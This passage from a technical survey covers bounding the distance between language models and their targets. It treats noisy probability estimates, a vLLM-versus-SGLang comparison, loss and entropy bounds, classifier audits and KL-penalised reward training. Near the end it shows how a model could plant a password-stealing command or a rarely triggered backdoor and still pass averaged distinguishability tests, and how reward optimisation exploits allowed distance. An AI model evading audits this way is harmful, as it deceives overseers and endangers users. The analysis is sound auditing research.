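They also require accurate probabilities. Canonne and Rubinfeld show that their method tolerates relative errors of up to about a quarter of the precision the auditor wants. For a precision of one in a million, the probability of a whole output would have to be correct to within about one part in four million. In Price and colleagues' most careful setup, the log-probabilities recorded for scoring matched those from generation only to within about 0.00004. At that level of error, an average over nine million outputs would have little sampling error, but the scores themselves would still be slightly wrong.

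### Estimating tiny distances in proportion

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that an estimator with a fixed absolute error cannot distinguish an exponentially small distance from zero. An error of 0.01, for example, is too large to show whether the distance is one in a million or one in a billion. They instead aim for a relative error, such as 10% of the true distance, and achieve it for several kinds of structured distribution with a running time that does not depend on how small the distance is.

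Anand, Benford and Guo (2026) do this for distributions with independent tokens in *Linear time approximation of the TV distance between product distributions*. Suppose a hidden coin flip chooses P or Q, and an observer reads a text from the chosen source, updating the probabilities of the two sources after each token. The gap between these probabilities starts at zero, and its expected size at the end of the text equals the TV. The symmetric estimator of Price and colleagues records only this final gap, which, when the distance is tiny, is usually almost zero but occasionally large. The algorithm of Anand and colleagues instead calculates the expected increase in the gap before each token is seen, and adds up these increases.

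The sum has the same expected value as the final gap, but its variance is at most the square of the total variation distance. As a result, 10,000 runs are enough to estimate the distance to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence, whether it is 0.1 or one in a billion. The runs form 25 groups of 400, and the estimate is the median of the group averages.

An auditor could compute the same sums for a language model, and they would still average to the TV distance. But the variance proof relies on independent tokens, which ensure that the distance over the remaining tokens never exceeds the distance over the whole text. Two language models might agree except after an opening that occurs once in a million texts, where they disagree completely. The sum is then zero unless a run draws that opening, so the auditor would still need millions of runs.

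### Exact probabilities, noisy probabilities and samples

Each output takes many queries, so the number of outputs measures only part of the work. Price and colleagues count each request about the next token after a given prefix as one query, and compare three kinds of access.

With exact log-probabilities, writing an output of n tokens takes n queries, and computing its probability takes another n for each of the two models. An estimate from 738 outputs of 500 tokens therefore takes about 1.1 million queries. The number of queries needed for an estimate with error ε grows in proportion to n/ε², and Price and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses the pairs of models that disagree only at the end of hidden paths. Each path is like a coin flip that takes about n queries to see, and the estimate requires about 1/ε² flips.

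With sample access, each query returns only one token drawn from the next-token distribution. The auditor can choose the prefix, which isn't possible with a service that returns only complete answers. The auditor can estimate a token's probability by repeating a query and counting how often the token appears. Price and colleagues give a method that takes about n²K/ε² queries, where K is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any step. The best earlier method took about n³m/ε⁵, where m is the vocabulary size. Qwen's developers recommend sampling from only the 20 most probable tokens, so K can be about 20 when m is 151,643.

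Noisy log-probabilities lie between these two cases. In the model of Price and colleagues, each query returns a next-token distribution with errors that average out over repeated queries. The parameter σ² measures the noise as the variance of the ratio of a token's returned probability to its true probability, averaged over tokens drawn from the true distribution. With exact access, σ² = 0. A single sampled token also counts as a very noisy distribution, which gives that token probability 1 and every other token 0. If K tokens are possible, its σ² is K − 1.

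The table compares the three for outputs of 500 tokens, ε = 0.05 and K = 20, and leaves out constants and logarithms. Price and colleagues measured the noise level σ = 0.019 on real software.

| Access | Cost of the method | In the example | Proven minimum | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | n/ε² | 200,000 | n/ε² | 200,000 |
| Noisy | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | 236,000 | (n + nσ²)/ε² | 200,000 |
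| Samples | n²K/ε² | 2 billion | nK/ε² | 4 million |

The method uses n times as many samples as the proven minimum, and nobody knows which of the two can be improved. The proof of the minimum uses models that output the same filler token at almost every step. At each step they have a 1/n chance of outputting a single informative symbol instead, and after that they output only filler. Only about one query in n therefore reveals anything useful.

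Estimating the distance from samples also takes far more queries in practice than estimating it from exact probabilities. In a simulation where the true distance was 0.388, it took about 600 times as many to reach a typical error of 0.05. Real text is even harder, because most long outputs contain at least one improbable token. In 500-token outputs from real software, the least probable token typically had a probability of about 0.0008, so an auditor would need more than a thousand samples at that position to expect to see it once. Price and colleagues tried a simple sample-based estimate with 250,000 samples per output and got less than a third of the true distance.

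### Why noise inflates the estimate

If an auditor compares a model with itself, every score should be zero because each output has the same probability in both cases. But if the two measurements contain random errors, the measured probabilities differ slightly, and the symmetric score is positive whichever one is larger. The errors therefore don't cancel when the auditor averages the scores, and the average stays above zero however many outputs the auditor draws.

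Small per-token errors add up over a long output. With σ = 0.019 and 500 tokens, two measurements of the same output's probability would typically differ by a factor of about 1.8, if the errors are independent and roughly normal. The model's estimated distance from itself would then be about 0.23. Averaging 16 repeated queries at every position before computing the score would reduce this to about 0.06.

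Price and colleagues used repeated queries to separate real differences from noise. They compared several routines for computing attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. In one comparison, both settings turned out to run the same routine, and the estimated distance kept falling towards zero as they repeated the queries more times. In another, two different routines had single-query errors of almost the same size, but the estimate levelled off at a positive value. Some noise comes from the routine itself, and some appears only when the server processes a query alongside other users' requests.

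Repetition is expensive if the auditor does it for every output. For a remaining bias of ε, the analysis of Price and colleagues calls for about nσ²/ε² repetitions at each of n positions, for each of about 1/ε² outputs. The total is n²σ²/ε⁴. They reduce it with multilevel Monte Carlo, a standard statistical technique:

1. Score many outputs with only a few repetitions each. The average is precise but biased.
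2. Take about half as many new outputs and score each one twice, once with the original number of repetitions and once with double that number. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the extra repetitions change the result.
3. Continue doubling the repetitions and halving the outputs, and add all the average differences to the first average.

Each difference compares two scores for the same output, so it varies little and few outputs are needed. The sum has the same expected value as an estimate that uses the highest number of repetitions for every output. The number of outputs halves each time the number of repetitions doubles, so each level takes about the same amount of work, and the total work falls to about n²σ²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

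On real software, the savings were smaller than this might suggest. Price and colleagues used 64 outputs as a pilot to choose the numbers of repetitions. In their best case, the multilevel method needed about 4.4 times fewer queries than a single number of repetitions chosen from the same pilot, and about 1.3 times fewer than the best single number chosen in hindsight. When there was almost no noise, it saved nothing. The highest level also needs enough repetitions, because a schedule that stopped at two settled on a wrong value no matter how many outputs it used.

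An upper confidence bound from noisy probabilities must therefore allow for both bias and sampling error. The constants in the proof by Price and colleagues limit the bias to √(32 × ((1 + σ²/r)ⁿ − 1)) with r repetitions. For n = 500 tokens and σ = 0.0003, this limit is 0.038 with single queries and 0.0095 with 16 repetitions. For σ = 0.019, the limit is vacuous with single queries, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2,300 repetitions. The formula also assumes that the noise variance is at most σ² at every prefix, but the measured values are averages. In one calibration, the noisiest 1% of positions had at least 12 times the average variance.

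Skipping the allowance would be unsafe because noise can make the estimate too high, but heavy noise can also make it too low, as in the failed attempt with samples. If an output contains tokens that never appear in the repeated samples from either model, its estimated probability is zero under both, and the method gives it a score of 0.

### Two programs running the same model

Price and colleagues tested their method on vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. Both ran Qwen3-0.6B with identical weights. Given the same prompt for a story about a robot learning to paint, each program generated 512 stories of exactly 500 tokens, choosing each token from the 20 most probable. The estimated TV was 0.586. If the 1,024 outputs were independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.62. This bound doesn't account for noise, which was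 low in this run.

About half of the estimate comes from tokens that one program excluded. A small numerical difference can move a token from 20th place to 21st, where its probability becomes zero. A story with even one token that the other program excluded has zero probability under that program and scores 1. About 29% of the stories contained such a token. These stories make the measured KL divergence infinite, but they don't make TV harder to estimate.

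The rest comes from small differences in the probabilities of tokens that both programs allowed. For the story prompt, the standard deviation of the differences in log-probability was 0.051 per token. If these differences are independent, their sum over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of about 1.14, so the two programs' probabilities for a story would typically differ by a factor of about three.

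The estimate changed considerably with the conditions of the measurement:

| Measurement | Estimated TV |
|---|---|
| Story prompt, 500 tokens, 20 candidate tokens | 0.586 |
| Coding prompt instead | 0.37 |
| 5 candidate tokens instead | 0.86 |
| 100 candidate tokens instead | 0.45 |
| Built-in scoring interface instead | 0.550 |
| Separate run of 2,000 tokens, first 500 only | 0.541 |
| Separate run of 2,000 tokens, full length | 0.677 |

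The programs agreed more closely on the coding prompt than on the story prompt, probably because the model was more certain of each token in code. The tokens it chose had an average probability of 0.70 for the coding prompt and 0.54 for the story. For both prompts, the typical disagreement about a token was about 0.09 times one minus that token's probability. Price and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative because it rests on only two prompts.

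With 5 candidate tokens, the estimated distance was 0.86, and excluded tokens accounted for 0.73 of it. With 100 candidates, the estimate fell to 0.45, and excluded tokens accounted for only 0.06. The estimate was still falling at 100, so these results do not show what the distance would be with no limit on candidates.

The distance grew with the length of the text, as it must, but the longer run also changed the measurement. SGLang reserves memory for the full length in advance, and 512 outputs of 2,000 tokens did not fit on the GPU, so it worked in smaller batches, which differed between generation and scoring. By the end, 52% of SGLang's outputs contained a token to which SGLang itself assigned zero probability during scoring. Some of the measured distance of 0.677 is therefore an artefact of the measurement.

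**Batching.** Price and colleagues also rescored the original stories in batches of 256 and 1,024, and the estimate fell from 0.586 to 0.363 and 0.423, respectively. They attribute the drop to batching, but they also scored with 100 candidate tokens instead of 20. Changing the candidates alone, for both writing and scoring, had already lowered the estimate to 0.45, so much of the drop may not be due to batching. The stories still came from the original batches, so neither figure measures the distance between two programs that both write and score in the new batch size.

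Both programs have a built-in function that returns the probability of a finished text, but it runs different calculations from those that generate text. In SGLang, this function assigned zero probability to 37% of the program's own outputs. Repeating the query does not help, because the function returns almost the same wrong answer every time. Price and colleagues instead made each program generate the text again, forcing it to choose the recorded token at every step and saving the probability it had calculated for that token just before. With this method, neither program gave zero probability to any of its own outputs.

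A reported distance needs to come with the prompts, output length, temperature, limit on candidate tokens, software, hardware, batch sizes, scoring method and number of repetitions. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a distance of 0.4 between two services exceeds the distance between two programs running the same weights.

Price and colleagues did not check whether any outputs were harmful. If one in a thousand of vLLM's stories were harmful, a distance of 0.586 would allow up to 58.7% of SGLang's to be harmful. The same distance is also consistent with identical harm rates, since the two programs can word their stories differently and still produce harmful ones equally often. Comparing the rates directly would require labelling the stories, and 512 labelled stories from each program would be enough to estimate the difference to within about 0.085 with 95% confidence.

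## What can be shown when the target is known only through samples?

The density-ratio estimators need each output's probability under both distributions. A source of human text, such as the web or a company's codebase, supplies documents but no probabilities. Any claim about a model's distance from such a source must rest on those documents and on assumptions about where they came from.

### A loss is an entropy plus a distance

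The most common measurement is the cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these token losses over a body of text. It is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the loss.

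For a target P and a model Q, the expected loss over whole outputs splits into two parts:

−Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

H(P) is the entropy of the target, −Σ P(x) ln P(x). It measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows every probability in P, so a perfect model still has a loss equal to the entropy. The KL divergence is the model's loss minus the entropy, so an upper bound on it requires a lower bound on the entropy. Nobody knows the entropy of human text.

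The table gives an example with a loss of 0.50 nats per token and two guesses about the entropy per token. It uses whichever of the Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber inequalities gives the smaller upper bound.

| Assumed entropy | KL per token | Bound on average next-token TV | Bound on TV over 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.316 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.316 | 0.991 |

Depending on the target's entropy, the same measured loss can correspond to a close match over 20 tokens or to almost no guarantee. If the entropy has to be guessed, a low guess is safer because it only loosens the bound, while overestimating the entropy can make the bound false. Zero is always a safe guess because the entropy of discrete outputs is never negative.

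The loss also gives a bound without any guess. For every output, the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) is at least their product, so the overlap of the two distributions is at least Σ P(x)Q(x), the average probability the model gives to the target's outputs. That average is at least e^(−loss), and therefore

TV ≤ 1 − e^(−loss).

If the loss is 0.50 nats per token, the average next-token TV is at most 0.39. Over 20 tokens, the total loss is 10 nats and the bound on the TV between whole sequences is 0.99995. A useful bound for text longer than a few words therefore requires the target's entropy.

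### What a falling loss shows

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, meaning models that have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 nats per token per year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after February 2026.

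The entropy depends only on the text source, so it cancels when we compare two models on the same source. Cao and Vempala use this fact throughout their proofs. For texts of n tokens, the difference between two models' KL divergences from the target is n times the difference between their losses per token. Lowering the loss by 0.156 nats per token therefore lowers the KL divergence from the target by 15.6 nats for texts of 100 tokens.

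The improvement of 15.6 nats over 100 tokens gives no upper bound on the newer model's KL divergence from the target. KL is never negative, so the older model's divergence must be at least 15.6 nats. The newer model's could be zero or 100 nats, and Pinsker's inequality is already vacuous at 2 nats.

A flattening loss curve would not show that the loss is close to the target's entropy. Researchers sometimes estimate the entropy, which is the floor for the loss, by fitting a curve to falling losses and reading off the level it approaches. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A curve fitted in late 2025 could easily have put the floor just below the loss at that time, but the loss then fell about seven times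 faster. Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) notes that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among four difficulties with that proposal.

The measurements are open to some doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that gives the code the same probability has a loss per token about 11% higher. Measuring loss per character would avoid this problem. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact.

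Even an exact figure would apply only to the base model and OpenAI's code. In reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The model that people use has also been through reinforcement learning, and its distance from human text may be very different.

### A substitute for the missing probabilities

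KL can be infinite even when TV is small, so a loss can also make a model look much worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

Training on this loss pushes a model to assign some probability to every oddity in its data, including garbled text. Training on TV would do this much less, but it requires the source's next-token probabilities. The observed next token alone is too crude a substitute for these probabilities, so Ji and colleagues propose TaiLr, which uses a mixture with weight γ on the observed token and weight 1 − γ on the model's own next-token distribution.

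In practice, TaiLr multiplies each token's ordinary loss by

q / (γ + (1 − γ)q),

where q is the probability the model gave to that token. With γ = 0.1, a token with q = 0.5 keeps 91% of its weight, and a token with q = 0.001 keeps about 1%. Training then mostly ignores tokens that the model finds very surprising. As γ approaches 0, every weight approaches 1 and the method becomes ordinary next-token training. At γ = 1 the model's own distribution drops out of the mixture, which removes a source of bias but makes the training signal noisier. Ji and colleagues found that the method improved the quality of generated text on several tasks.

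Down-weighting surprising tokens is risky because a surprising token may be something the model has yet to learn rather than noise. The substitute also can't certify the model's distance from the source, because it is a mixture that includes the model itself. The TV between the model and this mixture is exactly γ(1 − q), so it never exceeds 0.1 when γ = 0.1, however wrong the model is about the source.

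### How many samples would be enough?

In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from samples about a distribution over many outcomes.

A model produces strings of 40 random bits, so each of the 2⁴⁰ strings (about 1.1 trillion) is equally likely. The target either does the same or draws only from a secret, randomly chosen half of the strings. The TV distance is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. An auditor who draws 100,000 strings from the target has about 5 billion pairs to compare, and expects 0.0045 repeats in the first case and 0.0091 in the second. If no string repeats, which happens more than 99% of the time, the sample is a random list of distinct strings in either case and gives the auditor no evidence about which distance is correct. With four million strings, the expected numbers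 of repeats rise to about 7 and 15, and the auditor can begin to tell the two cases apart.

Testing whether the target equals a known model takes a number of samples that grows with the square root of the number of possible outcomes. Liam Paninski proved that no test of whether an unknown distribution is uniform can improve on this rate. If both distributions are known only through samples, some strings may be common in both, and their repeats hide the repeats that would reveal a difference. Gregory Valiant, Paul Valiant and others showed that the number of samples needed then grows as the two-thirds power of the number of outcomes. Estimating the distance takes a number of samples almost proportional to the number of outcomes, because an estimate must distinguish, say, 0.2 from 0.4, while an equality test only has to distinguish zero from a large distance.

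The table gives these orders of growth for binary strings. It leaves out constants and the dependence on the required precision.

| String length | Possible strings | Equality, one distribution known | Equality, both unknown | Estimating TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 76,000 |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 million | 107 million | 40 billion |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |

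About six tokens from a vocabulary the size of Qwen's contain a hundred bits of information. Equality tests are also of limited use for language models, because a trained model never exactly equals its target distribution, so a sensitive enough test would reject every model.

These are worst cases over all possible distributions, and human text is far from an arbitrary distribution. But a version of the argument applies directly to language models. Suppose a model writes texts of 1,000 tokens with an entropy of 0.5 nats per token, so a typical text has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. The target could be the model's own distribution, or it could pick at random from a fixed list of 10²⁰ texts that the model once wrote. A million samples from the list would include a repeated entry with a probability of only about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the samples look the same in both cases. The model's loss is also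 about 500 nats per text in both.

| | Target is the model itself | Target is the list |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per text | 500 nats | 500 nats |
| Entropy per text | 500 nats | 46 nats |
| KL per text | 0 nats | 454 nats |
| TV | 0 | almost exactly 1 |

Any procedure that computes a valid 95% upper confidence bound from a million samples must return a number close to 1 at least 95% of the time when the target is the list. A million samples are not enough to distinguish the list from the model, so the procedure must return a number close to 1 about as often when the model is perfect. Without assumptions about the source, an upper bound computed from samples of long texts is therefore vacuous.

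An upper bound requires an assumption that rules out targets such as a secret list of a model's outputs. Nobody believes that human writing is such a list, but the bound is only as reliable as the assumption that excludes it. The guarantees for maximum likelihood, for example, assume that the target belongs to a known class of models.

### What a classifier proves

Lower bounds need no such assumptions. Suppose a classifier reads one output at a time and labels it "target" or "model". Its balanced accuracy, a, is the average of the share of target outputs and the share of model outputs that it labels correctly. Let A be the set of outputs it labels "model". Then

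a = ½(1 − P(A)) + ½Q(A), so Q(A) − P(A) = 2a − 1.

A classifier's balanced accuracy, a, is the average of its accuracy on target outputs and its accuracy on model outputs. The probability that it answers "target" is 2a − 1 higher on target outputs than on model outputs. This difference can't exceed TV, so TV ≥ 2a − 1. The best distinguisher in the yes-or-no example has a balanced accuracy of 0.60, so TV is at least 0.20. Ordinary accuracy wouldn't give this bound, because a classifier that always answers "target" would be right 90% of the time on a collection in which 90% of the outputs came from the target.

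With real data, one has to test the classifier on outputs it was not trained on and allow for sampling error. If it correctly labels 60% of 2,000 such outputs, 1,000 from each source, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% lower confidence bounds of 0.573 on its accuracy and 0.145 on TV.

A classifier that does no better than chance does not prove an upper bound on the distance. It may be too small, have had too little training data, or have used the wrong features. In the secret list example, a classifier trained on a million texts from each source would have 50% accuracy, even with unlimited computing power, although the distance is almost 1.

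Audits of commercial models work on the same principle. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services with answers from the published weights of the models they advertised. The test measures whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. Of 31 services offering Llama models, 11 had a different output distribution from the published weights, which shows that the distance is above zero in each of those cases. The other 20 may also differ, because the test would miss a typical alteration nearly a quarter of the time. Its median power against known alterations was 77.4%, with an average of ten answers per prompt.

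Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt once to the service and many times to a local copy of the advertised model. They score all the answers and record where the service's answer ranks among the local ones. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. The rank is computed from the answer, and processing an answer this way can't increase the distance. So if 15% of the service's answers fall in the lowest tenth of the ranks, the average TV distance over the prompts is at least 0.05, before allowing for sampling error. But the ranks depend only on the scores, so a service that replaced half of its answers with different answers with the same scores would pass, even if the distance were 0.5.

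*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, ICLR 2025) limits the comparison to a chosen behaviour. Its test converts each output into a score, such as a toxicity rating, and compares a model's scores before and after a change. The auditor sets a tolerance, and the test raises an alarm only when the evidence points to a larger shift. It detected meaningful changes with a few hundred examples. The absence of an alarm does not establish that the shift is within the tolerance, since there may have been too few examples to detect a larger one.

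An auditor can get an upper bound for scores, though not for full outputs. If the auditor sorts toxicity ratings into ten bands, there are only 1,024 possible events, one for each set of bands. With 10,000 scored outputs from each model, the largest observed gap in any event's frequency plus 0.032 is a 95% upper confidence bound on the TV between the banded scores. The bound is useful if the score captures the harm in question, but it doesn't cover a planted security hole, which leaves toxicity unchanged.

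### False statements as a lower bound

Comparing how often the model and the target state falsehoods also gives a lower bound on TV. If the target never states falsehoods and the model states one in 5% of its outputs, TV is at least 0.05. If the target sometimes states falsehoods too, the lower bound is the difference between the two rates.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, for some kinds of facts, a calibrated model that learns from samples must generate falsehoods at or above a certain rate. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it makes with a given probability occur about that often in real text, on average. They consider arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as who had what for lunch. They assume that each training document contains at most one such fact and that all the facts in the documents are true.

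The model cannot have seen every fact in the source. To estimate how much it has missed, count the facts that appear exactly once in the training documents and divide by the number of documents, n. This is the Good–Turing estimate. A fact that appears once would have been missing if its document had been left out, so the share of such documents indicates how often the next document will contain something new. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about that much probability in total. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training documents,

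rate of falsehoods ≥ Good–Turing estimate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

For example, suppose a fifth of 10 million documents contain a fact found nowhere else, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. A perfectly calibrated model then generates false statements at least 19.7% of the time. The source contains none, so the TV distance between the two is at least 0.197.

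This form of the bound assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, and it is weak for facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known papers. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent those.

A developer can avoid the falsehoods by giving up calibration, but this does not bring the model closer to the source. A model that repeats only facts from its training documents produces no falsehoods in this setting. But the source has about 20% of its probability on facts missing from those documents, and the model gives them none, so TV is still at least about 0.20. This distance comes from what the sample left out, and training can only change whether the model puts the missing probability on invented facts or on facts from the documents.

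Closeness to human text and truthfulness can conflict. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. They consider this consistent with their account that later training reduces falsehoods but worsens calibration.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 follow-up, extends the argument to prompts and other kinds of errors by using the generator as a classifier. The classifier labels an output valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and is tested on an even mix of valid and invalid outputs. Apart from correction terms for calibration and the number of valid answers, the model's rate of invalid outputs is at least twice the classifier's error rate. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the mix, the model therefore produces errors at least about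 20% of the time. If the target makes no errors, the total variation distance between it and the model is also at least about 0.20.

### Closeness that limited tests cannot break

Samples cannot give an upper bound that holds for every possible test, but they can give one for a limited set of tests. The number of samples needed grows only slowly with the number of tests. With 100,000 outputs from each source, the observed gaps for a million tests fixed in advance are all within about 0.013 of the true gaps, with 95% confidence. For a single test, the margin would be 0.006.

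About 55 million outputs from each source would be enough to estimate the gap shown by every program up to 1,000 bytes long to within 0.01, even though there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such programs. Collecting that many outputs is feasible, but nobody can run 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ programs to find the one that shows the largest gap. Training a classifier is a quick way to look for a program that shows a large gap, but it isn't guaranteed to find one.

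A model can also pass limited tests while its TV distance from the target is huge. A standard pseudorandom generator can expand a secret 128-bit key into a million bits that, as far as cryptographers know, no practical test can distinguish from coin flips. A model that outputs coin flips would have a loss of about 693,000 nats per string, but the entropy of the generator's output is at most 89 nats. TV is almost 1 because the generator can produce only a tiny share of all the strings. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Wilson, 2026) treats such content as random for any observer with limited computing power and separates it from the structure that such an observer can learn. A loss that has stopped falling may therefore be far above the entropy, by an amount that no practical model could remove.

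Cao and Vempala prove that next-token training can limit how well a large set of restricted tests distinguishes a model from its source, without anyone running the tests. These tests, called distinguishers, are recurrent neural networks with a k-token window, which read text one token at a time and keep a working memory. The model is ε-indistinguishable from the source if no test with at most ℓ nodes has an average advantage above ε across all positions.

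Bounding KL is one way to meet this standard. Cao and Vempala show that a test that sees k tokens of an n-token text has an advantage of at most √(k × KL/(2n)). If KL is 0.001 nats per token, a test that sees 20 tokens has an advantage of at most 0.1, whether the documents are 200 or 20,000 tokens long. For the longer documents, the same KL per token gives only a vacuous bound on TV. But an upper bound on KL again depends on the target's entropy, which is unknown.

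The main theorem avoids the entropy by using boosting. Suppose some test has an advantage α, so it returns "1" more often on the model's continuations than on the target's. The proof divides the text into blocks of k tokens and, in each block, multiplies the model's probability for every continuation that the test marks "1" by e^(−α). It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so the new model produces the marked continuations less often. In each block, KL falls by at least α times the test's advantage there, minus α²/2 to account for the rescaling. The first block can start at any of k positions, and the proof uses the one where the test's advantage is largest. Over the whole text, KL falls by at least α²n/(4k), which lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token.

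A successful test can therefore always be turned into a better model. A network that contains both the old model and the test can carry out the reweighting, and it is only slightly larger than the old model. If the best network of that larger size has almost the same loss as the best network of the original size, no successful test can exist, and the developer can conclude this without considering any particular test.

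The developer therefore chooses a model size at random from a large range, trains that model to the lowest possible loss, and does the same for the next size up. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k), the developer keeps the first model, and otherwise continues to larger sizes. Because the loss can't fall below zero, only a limited number of large drops are possible, and the first two sizes are enough with at least 90% probability. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.000025 nats per token. The developer can compare two losses without knowing the entropy, but measuring such a small difference would take a large held-out set.

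The theorem assumes that the trained network has the lowest expected loss on the source itself of any network its size. Real training uses gradient descent on a finite sample, which may not find such a network. The theorem also concerns recurrent networks, while most current language models are transformers.

The required size is polynomial, proportional to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴. For a window of 100 tokens, ε = 0.1 and tests with a million nodes, this is about 10¹⁴ nodes before constants. The running time is the greater obstacle because its bound contains the factor (k2ᵏ) raised to a power proportional to k/ε². Even for a window of 10 tokens, with ε = 0.1 and the constant in the exponent taken as 1, this factor is about 10⁴⁰¹⁰.

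A long running time is expected because checking an answer can be far easier than finding one. Suppose the training documents contain logic puzzles followed by correct solutions. A small test can check a solution, so a model that passes all small tests must solve most of the puzzles, and no known method does that quickly when the puzzles are hard.

For safety, averaging over positions is a more serious limitation than the running time. Suppose every program in the source is harmless and 10,000 tokens long. Suppose also that the model always inserts a 20-token command at the 5,000th token that sends the user's passwords to a stranger. Every program the model writes is harmful, and TV is 1. But a test's 20-token window can include part of the command from at most 20 of the 10,000 starting positions, so the test's advantage is at most 0.002. A model that is 0.1-indistinguishable from the source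 could therefore behave this way. To rule it out, ε would have to be below 0.002, which would make the required network more than six million times larger.

The prefixes also come from the source, so the average gives almost no weight to situations that rarely occur there. If a backdoor's trigger phrase appears in one document in ten million, no test can detect the backdoor with an advantage above 10⁻⁷.

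## Does a bound still protect when the model is trained against a reward?

In the cases so far, a model differed from its target because of imperfect learning or different software. Reinforcement learning changes a model on purpose. The model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers. For chatbots, the reward function is often another model trained on people's judgments, and it scores some answers wrongly.

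Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the usual safeguard, a penalty for distance from a reference policy. The reference is normally the model as it was before this stage of training. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy‖reference).

The reward model should make smaller errors on outputs like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near such outputs. A larger β keeps the policy nearer. Some developers adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence close to a chosen value.

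### How reward training uses the distance it is allowed

Suppose a developer applies no penalty and accepts any policy within total variation distance 0.01 of the reference. Among these policies, the one with the highest average reward moves probability 0.01 from the lowest-scoring outputs to the highest-scoring one. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that act over many steps. Under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely than under the reference, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted policy.

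If the highest-scoring output is harmful, the optimal solution is the worst case that a TV bound allows, such as a rise in that output's probability from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

Under a KL penalty, by contrast, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so an output that is impossible under the reference stays impossible. Cohen and colleagues consider KL the safer choice for this reason. KL protects less well against outputs that are merely rare. If the reference produces a harmful output with probability one in a million, a KL limit of 0.01 nats allows the policy to produce it with probability 0.0016, about 1,600 times as often.

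### Trust regions

A second reason training algorithms limit distance is to keep their estimates accurate. At each step, a fixed copy of the model generates a batch of outputs, which the algorithm uses to estimate how much better a slightly changed model would score. The estimate is reliable only for models close to the copy, which make up the trust region.

For example, suppose a policy writes two letters and earns a reward of 1 for "aa" and 0 for anything else. The old policy writes each "a" with probability 0.5, and the new one with probability 0.6. The average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.36, an improvement of 0.11. The standard estimate multiplies each old output's reward by the sum of the relative changes in its tokens' probabilities, then averages the results. A quarter of the old outputs are "aa", and each of their two tokens becomes 20% more likely, so the estimate is 0.25 × (0.2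 + 0.2) = 0.10. This is 0.01 too low because the estimate treats the two changes separately, without accounting for how the new policy more often has an "a" already written when it reaches the second letter.

The classical bound on this error combines two factors at each position t. Let ε be the largest next-token TV between the two policies after any prefix, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The change in how the policy chooses token t can alter the expected reward by at most 2ε, and by the sum bound, the distributions over prefixes differ by at most (t − 1)ε. The error at position t is at most twice the product of these factors. Adding up all T positions gives

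true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2T(T − 1)ε².

In the example, the subtracted penalty is 0.04 and the true error is 0.01. The penalty grows with the square of the length, so it soon becomes useless for long outputs.

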